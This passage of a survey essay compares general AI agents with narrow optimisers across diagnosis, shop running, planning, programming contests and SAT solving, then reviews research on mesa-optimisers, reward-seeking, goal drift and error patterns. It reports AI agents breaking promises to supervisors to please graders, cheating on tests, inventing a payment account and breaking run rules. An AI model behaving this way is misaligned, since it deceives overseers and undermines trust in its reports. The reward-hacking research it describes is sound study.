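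MAI-DxO prompts a language model to play several doctors with different jobs. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses the tests that best separate them, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks the others' work. This resembles the calculation with the card reader, but uses rough judgement instead of exact probabilities.

The arrangement mostly improved the choice of tests. Without it, OpenAI's o3 identified the disease in 78.6 per cent of cases and spent about $7,850 per case. With it, o3 reached about 80 per cent and spent roughly $2,400. On its own, o3 had evidently paid for a lot of information that didn't change its answer. A setting that favoured accuracy over cost raised the success rate to 85.5 per cent.

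The doctors in that comparison averaged 20 per cent, but the contest was rather unfair because they couldn't consult books or websites. The newer study, which *Science* published in October 2026, let doctors use reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right in 83 per cent of the very hard cases and the generalist physicians in 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent, so the system's advantage isn't confined to rare diseases.

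These are strong results on deciding what to find out, but the simulation leaves out some of the uncertainty that doctors face. Its patients answer every question, and nobody gets worse while waiting for a test result. A published case also has a diagnosis that experts eventually agreed on, whereas many people who visit a doctor recover before anyone learns what was wrong.

### Running a shop for months

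Running a shop involves all four kinds of uncertainty and lasts long enough for small errors to build up. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the office shop, also built a simulated version, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). *Vending-Bench* gave agents $500 and a vending machine with a fee of $2 a day. The agents had to find products, email suppliers, set prices and restock. Demand depended on price, weather and the day of the week, but nobody told the agents how.

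Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in money and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In one failure, the agent believed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and tried to put the missing goods into the vending machine. It then decided that the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Checking the storage inventory would have corrected the original mistake. Such breakdowns didn't tend to happen when the context window filled up, so poor memory doesn't explain them the way it explains the low scores on ARC-AGI-3.

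The second version of Andon Labs' benchmark lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. In late 2025 GPT-5.1 ended with about $1,470. In one run it paid a supplier before settling what it was buying, then learned that the company had gone bankrupt. Gemini 3 Pro, which was better at looking for good prices, reached about $5,480, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,020. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are better evidence of which behaviour succeeds at the task than of how well agents can do. The successful agents spent more effort on finding out whom to buy from.

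Anthropic's real shop, Project Vend, had similar problems in 2025. The agent sometimes quoted prices without checking what an item cost, and sold metal cubes at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also failed to use readily available information about demand. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

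The second phase used newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer, an easy check it had been skipping. The procedure couldn't cover rules that nobody had thought of. The agent was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

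Paktechstan, a technology news site, reported in December 2026 that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that every business lost money. Three days is too little time to judge a business, or for an agent to learn much about its customers.

### Older evidence of weak exploration and overconfidence

Researchers have also studied exploration in a much simpler setting, the bandit problem. The player has several buttons, each with an unknown probability of paying out, and must choose between the button that has done best so far and others that might be better.

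*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on problems of this kind. In one version, the best of five buttons paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.4. A player who tries each button once and then sticks to one that paid will abandon the best button at least 35 per cent of the time, because that is how often the best button fails on its only trial while at least one other pays. Most of the models' configurations made some version of this mistake, and often never returned to the best button. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and it did so when it could reason in writing and received a summary of its results instead of the raw history.

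An agent may know the right method and still not use it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that small Gemma 2 models reasoned correctly 87 per cent of the time about a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown rewards. Even when their reasoning was correct, the models chose the button that looked best so far more often than the one their reasoning recommended. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made them explore more.

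Neither result fairly describes the leading models of late 2026. Astra could hardly have beaten the human baseline on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels if it had kept repeating the first action that seemed to work. But ARC-AGI-3 has no random payoffs, so it doesn't test whether a model will retry an option that did badly by chance. The required price checks in Project Vend also suggest that models that can investigate don't always do so when an easy answer is available, although those models are a year old too.

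The way developers test and train models may make them overconfident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 30 per cent sure therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 0.75, the model loses 3 points for an error, and the same guess loses 1.8 points on average. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75 per cent sure.

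Researchers first described this problem in older models, but newer ones still have it. In Han and colleagues' laboratory-science test, models drew unsupported conclusions. The models tested included Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved. One difference between the two tests is that an agent playing a game finds out on its next move that a belief is wrong, whereas a wrong conclusion about an experiment may go uncorrected until somebody repeats the work. An agent in a shop will soon learn that a delivery hasn't arrived, but it may never learn that a customer stopped coming because they disliked a new sandwich.

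## When does a narrow optimiser still do better?

A narrow optimiser can do better when people can write down all the facts, rules and goals relevant to a problem. General knowledge then matters much less, and the optimiser can use all its computing power to find the answer. In a shop, nobody can write all of this down, which is largely why an agent is useful there.

### Planning on equal terms

AI planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a stated goal. Researchers write such tasks in a formal language called PDDL. One file defines the types of object and the available actions, including what must be true before each action and what it changes. A second file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. If a truck in Paris has to take a package to London, one valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

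A classical planner is a program that searches for such plans. It keeps a list of states it could reach and uses a heuristic, an estimate of how many steps remain, to choose which to explore next. Planners often get this estimate by solving an easier version of the task in which nothing stops being true, so a truck that drives from Paris to London still counts as being in Paris too. A planner accepts any task written in the language, which makes it broader than a Go program, but it can't do anything else.

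*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares planners with language models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some tasks involved hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The planners and language models received the same files. Each planner had 30 minutes per task, one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory. The language models had no tools, so they had to work out the plan in text. Their prompt also contained two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. A separate program checked every plan.

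Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. Language models have improved very fast, since GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved only 20.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the files with a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, which doesn't use the meanings of words such as "truck". GPT-5's total fell to 152, but Gemini's fell only to 231. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain.

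| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Making sandwiches for children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Collecting samples with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes in a warehouse | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
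| Delivering packages by truck | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All eight | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini often recognised a familiar puzzle despite the scrambled names. In its written reasoning, for example, it identified the box-pushing tasks as Sokoban from their structure alone. But it never recognised the sandwich, lift, rover or spanner tasks, and in those four domains scrambling reduced the number of tasks it solved only from 141 to 134. Memory of similar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

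The totals are close, but the two systems are good at different things. Gemini did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in making sandwiches. Scorpion Maidu solved nearly twice as many rover tasks as Gemini and every lift task. Someone who used the better system in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, but they would have needed to know the results beforehand.

The leading models have improved since this test, and they may now win in more of the domains. The computing resources they need are a more lasting disadvantage. The planners typically needed only seconds on one core, while DeepSeek-R1, another model in the test, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. It would make little sense for a company that plans lift journeys all day to use a large language model for each one.

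A planner can also guarantee that its plan is the shortest possible. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, but note that planners still have a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest one. The planner uses a heuristic that never overestimates how many steps remain. Suppose it has found a plan with 12 steps. For each state it hasn't yet explored, it adds the steps taken to reach that state to the estimate of those remaining. If none of these totals is below 12, there is no shorter plan and the planner can stop. A language model may also write a 12-step plan, but it has no comparable record of the alternatives it has ruled out. A checking program can confirm that the model's plan works, but not that it is the shortest.

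An agent with a code interpreter could turn a manager's description of the day's deliveries into the two files and run a planner on them, instead of doing the planning itself. Corrêa and colleagues consider combinations of this kind promising. However, the guarantee would cover only the planner's part of the work. If the model left out the fact that one road is closed at night, the planner would return the shortest plan on the assumption that the road is always open.

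### Training a general model for one contest

Developers can also narrow a general model by training it further on one type of task. NVIDIA did this for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. On the contest's 2024 problems, o3 had beaten its more specialised relative, o1-ioi. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system, which scored 535.4 of 600 points. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

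NVIDIA collected 22,000 problems from earlier contests and programming websites. A stronger model wrote solutions with full reasoning, and NVIDIA trained its own Nemotron-3-Ultra to imitate them. The result was Ultra-CC, which then worked in a feedback loop called GenCorrect:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system discards those that don't compile.
2. The system picks ten programs that differ as much as possible. It repeatedly adds the program least similar to those already chosen, groups the others around these ten, and takes the most promising program from each group.
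3. It submits the ten programs. The contest server returns the points each one earned on each subtask.
4. The system records the best score so far on every subtask. It gives the model these scores and three of the earlier programs, chosen to preserve what already works, address what is missing and keep some variety.
5. The model writes the next set of programs.

Five rounds use up the contest's 50 submissions per problem. On the 2025 problems, the loop raised Ultra-CC's average score from 343.9 after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. The scores for individual subtasks probably helped a lot. In another contest, where the server reported only whether a program had passed everything, progress stopped after about two rounds.

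For the live contest, NVIDIA enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs. It ran them on generated test inputs to help choose the final ten, much as the o1-ioi pipeline had. The team later repeated the contest five times with the ordinary loop, which averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score lies within that range, so the larger final round may have made little difference. At least one of the repeats scored just below the best human.

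NVIDIA's system kept to the contestants' time limits and had no internet access, but it used up to 760 graphics processors at once. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking. The result is strong evidence of what such a system can do in ten hours, but it is hardly an equal comparison with the contestants.

The result is weaker evidence for specialisation itself. NVIDIA first trained Ultra-CC for programming contests in general, and that version earned 50.7 per cent of the points on single attempts at the 2025 problems. Three models without this training did better. GLM-5.2 earned 66.0 per cent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 56.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55.3. For the live contest, NVIDIA retrained its model on solutions by GLM-5.2, which raised its score to 59.4 per cent, then compressed it to run 3.7 times faster, which lowered the score to 52.8. The contest system therefore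 used a model that was weaker than GLM-5.2 at single attempts, and made up the difference with many attempts and good feedback. A fairer test of specialisation would put GLM-5.2 in the same loop, with the same number of processors.

Specialisation did much more for a small model. Nemotron-3-Nano uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time, compared with Ultra's 55 billion. Training on contest problems raised its share of the points from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent, slightly above the 45.5 per cent that Ultra scored before such training. Anyone who needs the same type of work done very often can save a lot of computing power this way.

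General-purpose reasoning models had already come close to the top of this contest without special training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that OpenAI entered a group of these models in 2025, which ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. In 2026 an OpenAI model also won the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest for elite programmers, with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

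### The argument for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give the most direct defence of narrow systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality and build systems that quickly learn to outperform people at particular useful tasks.

Their first argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method is best for every problem. Suppose a program has to predict whether the sandwich shop will sell out tomorrow, given that it sold out on each of the last three days. If every possible sequence of days were equally likely, half of those that begin with three sold-out days would continue with a fourth, so any prediction rule would be right half the time. A rule can do better only if it assumes something true about shops, for example that busy days tend to come together.

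This is a good argument against a system that can do everything, but a poor one against a language model, because real tasks have a lot in common and a model can learn many of the right assumptions from text about other shops. The theorem doesn't establish how narrow a successful system has to be.

Limited resources are a more practical reason to specialise. A system of a given size that learns only one task can devote all its capacity to it. Learning several related tasks can help with each of them, but unrelated tasks may require conflicting changes to the same parameters during training, an effect called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose designers built its structure and training around that one problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict protein shapes as well.

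They allow one exception, for a system that develops specialised parts internally. Many large language models already have a version of this, since they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. This is a considerable concession, because a system with one part for proteins and another for laundry is still general to the person using it.

Another challenge to the argument is what the AI researcher Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson: methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this and expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they think a system will still benefit from training on proteins alone.

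Tests on language models only partly support this view. On laboratory-science questions that Han and colleagues assembled, general models did better than models with extra scientific training, the best of which scored only 29.0 per cent. Han and colleagues caution that the models also differed in size and training, so the gap may not come from specialisation. The questions also range across several sciences, whereas AlphaFold always receives the same type of input and predicts the same type of result. A field such as chemistry may be too broad to count as one task.

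Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, is narrow in its output rather than its subject. It reads a question, picks one of up to 255 options and gives each a probability, without writing any reasoning. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 19 language models on 13 multiple-choice tests. Jev had the best score on two of them, including 97.6 per cent on school science questions. On MathQA, a set of word problems, it scored 75.0 per cent, lower than all 19 language models and 17.7 points below the median of the six leading ones. Even Mistral-7B, a small model that was at least 13 points behind Jev on every other test, did slightly better. A plausible explanation is that the language models could write out the calculation before choosing. Choosing without written reasoning is enough when the system mostly has to recognise the answer rather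 than work it out.

Specialisation can also mean fixing the procedure around a general model. Researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia tested this in *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026). Their system follows set stages to turn a formal diagram of a business process, with every step and branch already specified, into a working agent. They compared it with two general coding agents, Roo and Cline, using the same language model for all three. The bank's system produced agents that were 9 to 20 percentage points better at making exactly the right tool calls, and it used over 95 per cent fewer tokens to produce them. Its agents also varied less from one attempt to the next, which is important to a bank.

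The researchers diagrammed all ten processes themselves, and the processes were so regular that an ordinary fixed program could have run them. The specialised system also took more work upfront to build. The study is good evidence that general agents waste effort on structured, repetitive jobs, but it provides little evidence about jobs nobody has diagrammed.

### Agents that write narrow optimisers

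The main drawback of narrow optimisers has always been the cost of building them. A company might spend months on a program for one type of problem, so a general program that runs five times slower is often cheaper overall. This changes if an agent can write the specialised program in an afternoon.

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, tried this on the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT formula combines variables that can be true or false with the words "and", "or" and "not". The problem is to find values that make the whole formula true, or to prove that there are none. Suppose a shop needs Ana or Ben at work. Ana works only if Chloe does, and Ben and Chloe refuse to work together. As a formula, this is

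(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Putting Ana and Chloe at work and leaving Ben at home satisfies all three parts. With three people there are only eight combinations to try, but with 100 there are about 10^30. Engineers use SAT to check circuits and software and to find compatible versions of programs. They usually rely on general solvers that researchers have improved over decades, partly through a regular competition.

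General solvers handle some formulas badly because they don't use the structure of the problem the formulas encode. One family in the study encodes whether a given number of rooks fit on a chessboard without sharing a row. A general solver processes thousands of variables and may search a huge number of placements. A specialised solver can detect the chessboard structure, compare the number of rooks with the number of rows, and immediately determine that nine rooks don't fit in eight rows.

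Green and colleagues took 189 families of formulas from a public collection. For each family, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 80 per cent of the formulas for training and asked it to write a fast solver from scratch. The agent had up to two hours of working time and no web access. It could submit its program for evaluation ten times and received the results on the training formulas. The researchers kept the other 20 per cent hidden for the final test.

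The score follows the competition's rule, known as PAR-2. For each formula, a solver receives

- t, the time it took in seconds, if it gives the right answer within the time limit T;
- 2T in any other case.

The solver's score is the average over all formulas, and lower is better. In these experiments T was 600 seconds. A solver that needs 10, 50 and 100 seconds for three formulas and fails on a fourth, which counts as 1,200 seconds, scores (10 + 50 + 100 + 1,200)/4 = 340. A single failure can therefore outweigh many small gains in speed.

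The study compared each specialised solver with the past competition winner that did best on the family's training formulas. On average, the specialised solvers' scores were 12 times better. When Green and colleagues included the time needed to check the answers, the average improvement fell to 5 times, and the specialised solver was still better in 121 of the 189 families. The scores include penalties for unsolved formulas, so part of the gain comes from solving more of them, although the result is usually described as being five times faster.

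A run cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half. For each family, the study made three runs with different proof formats and kept the solver with the best training score, so the headline result cost about $111 per family. A single run still produced an average improvement of 4.4 times.

### What makes automatic specialisation possible

Green and colleagues give three conditions for this method. The workloads must vary, because otherwise the general program is already specialised. The objective must be measurable, so that the agent can tell whether a new version is better. There must also be an efficient way to check the results, because half a million lines of code that an agent wrote in a few hours shouldn't be trusted unchecked.

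SAT meets the last condition unusually well. If a solver gives values for the variables, a simple program can check whether they make the formula true. If the solver reports that no solution exists, it must supply a proof, which a small, formally verified program checks. One of the solvers, written for circuit-routing formulas, read very long lines in pieces and sometimes lost a minus sign where two pieces met. The checker rejected the resulting wrong answer. In a program without such a check, this fault could have gone unnoticed for years.

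The agent still needs watching even when its answers are checked. Green and colleagues audited every run, found seven that broke the rules, and repeated those runs.

The specialised solvers were sometimes brittle. In one family, the hidden test happened to include the family's only formula with renamed variables and reordered parts. The agent had never seen such a formula, and its solver's score on the family was 10,000 times worse than the general solver's. Without that formula, its score was 14 times better. Nearly all the solvers contain code to recognise formulas they don't fit, so a sensible user would pass those formulas to a general solver.

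Specialisation also takes preparation, so it saves time overall only when there are enough formulas to solve. Suppose a general solver needs 10 seconds per formula and a specialised one needs 2. Each formula saves 8 seconds, so it takes 675 formulas to make up for an hour and a half of preparation, ignoring financial cost. In simulations with real formulas, some form of specialisation was the best choice for most families once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve, whatever the number of processor cores.

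Specialised solvers that did well on test formulas weren't always faster in real software. Green and colleagues put them into five real systems. In two that compare circuit designs, the specialised solvers were faster on new designs even with checking, although one could handle only half of the new cases. In two that verify software, the existing solvers remained faster, partly because they can reuse work from one question to the next. In Conda, which installs compatible software packages, the specialised solver was roughly 20 times slower than a narrow optimiser that engineers had already built for package problems.

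Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred prototype solvers into one general-purpose solver, which won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition but was not the overall winner. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe, lists satsuma-iter+kissat as the main track's winner, with 276 formulas solved. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers that AI has written or tuned compete in their own subcategories and can't win the regular prizes. The developers of the 2025 overall winner had already used a language model to improve an existing solver. The 2026 result goes further because agents wrote the component solvers from scratch.

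### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has used both a narrow optimiser and a language model to search for better algorithms. AlphaTensor, a 2022 adaptation of AlphaZero, searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) using fewer multiplications. Its designers turned the problem into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers, each move subtracts a simple pattern from it, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The number of moves equals the number of multiplications in the resulting algorithm. For four-by-four matrices, the school method takes 64 multiplications and the previous best method took 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, though it works only in arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1.

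AlphaEvolve, from 2025, starts with a program instead of a game. Gemini models suggest changes to the program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the models then build on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. It also improved the rule that assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

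Like AlphaZero, AlphaTensor needs a new game and new training for each new problem. AlphaEvolve needs a starting program and a way of scoring it, so it could work on both matrices and data centres. The improved scheduling rule it produced for data centres is a small, fast program that runs without a language model.

### Choosing between them

The sandwich shop could divide its work in the same way. An agent could write an ordering program, test it on old sales and let it run every night for almost nothing. The agent would need to return to it only when something outside the program changed, such as the supplier's prices or the opening hours. The program should also alert the agent when sales no longer look like those it was written for.

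| | Use a narrow optimiser when | Use an agent when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The same type of problem comes up often enough to repay the cost of building it | The job is rare, or every case is different |
| Speed | Answers must come within seconds or less, or in very large numbers | Minutes or hours are acceptable |
| Guarantees | Someone needs a proof that the answer is correct or the best possible | A good answer is enough |
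| Stability of the task | The inputs, rules and objective will stay the same for a long time | They change during the work, or nobody has fully defined them |
| Ease of checking | A program can score each answer, which also makes it safer to let an agent write the optimiser | A person has to judge the result, or its quality appears only much later |

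## Do agentic systems still optimise something, and how do their failures differ?

The owner of a narrow optimiser can usually say what it optimises. The newsvendor formula maximises expected profit, and AlphaZero picks moves that should win the game. People who call an agent an optimiser may mean that optimisation produced its model, that it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal in a given task, or that it has an objective of its own that stays the same from one task to the next.

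Optimisation produced the model: training searches for parameter values that reduce a loss or earn more reward. This tells us little about what the finished model does, because a search can produce something that doesn't search. For example, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs generally doesn't search for anything when it classifies one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues drew this distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where they call the training process the base optimiser and a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

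AlphaZero is an optimiser in both senses, since its training searches for good parameters and its tree search looks for good moves. Its designers wrote the tree search and the rules of the game decide who has won, so we know what the search is for. A language-model agent can search too, as when the sandwich shop agent compares wholesalers by the profit each would bring. But that criterion came from the owner's instruction, and the next day the same model might help a customer bargain with the shop. The comparison is evidence that the agent can pursue a goal within a task, but not that its model has an objective that outlasts the task.

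A model with a stable objective of its own would err in the same direction across many tasks, and a more capable version would push harder in that direction. If a model mostly follows its context, its errors should change with the context.

### The case that training produces score-seekers

In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader, the program or model that scores each attempt. A developer wants working software, but the grader can reward only what it can check. As long as the grader's scores match what the developer wants, a model that does what the developer wants and a model that does whatever it predicts the grader will accept get the same rewards, so training can't favour one over the other. When the grader makes a mistake, the second model gets more reward. Developers also train models on many tasks with different graders, and working out what the grader checks helps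 in all of them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this happens. They used saved versions, or checkpoints, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The test works by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. The researchers train one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
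2. They train a second copy on documents that swap these preferences.
3. Both copies receive the same programming job, which they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy breaks the promise.

A model should keep the promise more often in the first case if it follows its developers, and more often in the second if it follows the grader.

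| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Promises broken, early checkpoint | Promises broken, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

Both checkpoints sided with the grader, and the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late checkpoint was evidently able to behave honestly, since it did so when it had learned that honesty would score well. Across 14 tests on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, the average tendency to side with the grader also rose, though unevenly. Højmark and colleagues then compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with versions that other people had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the versions trained to cheat.

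*SpecBench* (2026), which studies long programming tasks, cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of such cheating from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. In another that it cites, a first stage of training in which only 1 per cent of the examples showed cheating led to severe cheating once reinforcement learning began.

This is strong evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks will score well, but weaker evidence for a stable objective. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation, since a model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training and never do so in ordinary conversation. The figures also do not describe the version of o3 that customers used,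 which had safety training.

Reward-seeking may be harder to measure in newer models. When a grader's preference conflicted with a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code the user preferred. That is the right behaviour, but a reward-seeking model would do the same if it thought the real grader was checking for loyalty to users.

### Agents that don't use their full ability

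If agents were single-minded optimisers, they would use all their ability on whatever task they had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far they fall short of this. Their definition separates effort from skill:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result the model could reach with its skills. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

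In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three to five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 measurements is typically off by 0.2. To find R*, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the full task. Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 16.8, and the model's real towers average 16.2. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

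All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only partly.

AlphaZero never skimps in this way, because its software runs the search for every move. The language models' skimping does not show that they had no objective. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which Everitt and colleagues point out could conflict with careful measuring. A model that stops after one measurement may be balancing the user's goal against a trained preference for brevity. The models tested are also old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's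 responses.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model, as it moved through mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of attempts, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent took that route 67 per cent of the time.

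A route-finding program would ignore the key because it compares routes only by length. The agent was pursuing the goal, and signals inside its network contained a rough map of where it and the goal were. But keys usually matter in mazes and in stories about mazes, and that association led the agent slightly off course.

### Goals that drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied it by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave the agent one goal, such as maximising profit. The agent then received news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but none of them told it to change its goal. The drift score compares each run with one that had no such messages.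 If an agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that serve its assigned goal without the messages, and 60 per cent with them, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Emphatic instructions that called profit the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human fund manager might also change course if investors kept writing to ask for it.

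In a second version of the test, whose results are harder to explain away, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, and then to switch back. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Across the models, agents failed to sell old shares more often than they bought wrong new ones.

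Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by changing what filled the context before the switch. A long message that repeated a single token caused little drift, so distance from the original instruction can't have been the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with meaningless sentences, the agents increasingly kept producing nonsense. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

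Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 rounds, while GPT-4o mini still did. The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without written reasoning continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal in this test, and only GPT-5.1 stayed reliable across all the variations.

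In another variation, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote its standing instructions to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning kept pursuing profit. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal. It is simpler to suppose that Qwen continued whatever the record showed than that it had a stubborn objective of its own, because the same model had abandoned profit after taking over GPT-4o mini's record.

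### Are the errors consistent or scattered?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through the errors themselves. If a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, repeated attempts at the same task should go wrong in the same way. If it is a "hot mess", they should go wrong in different ways. The researchers split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

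Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the attempts differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, if a software repair is scored 1 for passing a single test and 0 for failing it, and an agent passes in seven runs out of ten, the average squared error is 0.3. The average result is 0.7, which is 0.3 below a pass, so bias² is 0.09 and the variance is the remaining 0.21. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.21 divided by 0.3, or 0.7. If the agent failed every time, error-incoherence would be zero because the results wouldn't vary.

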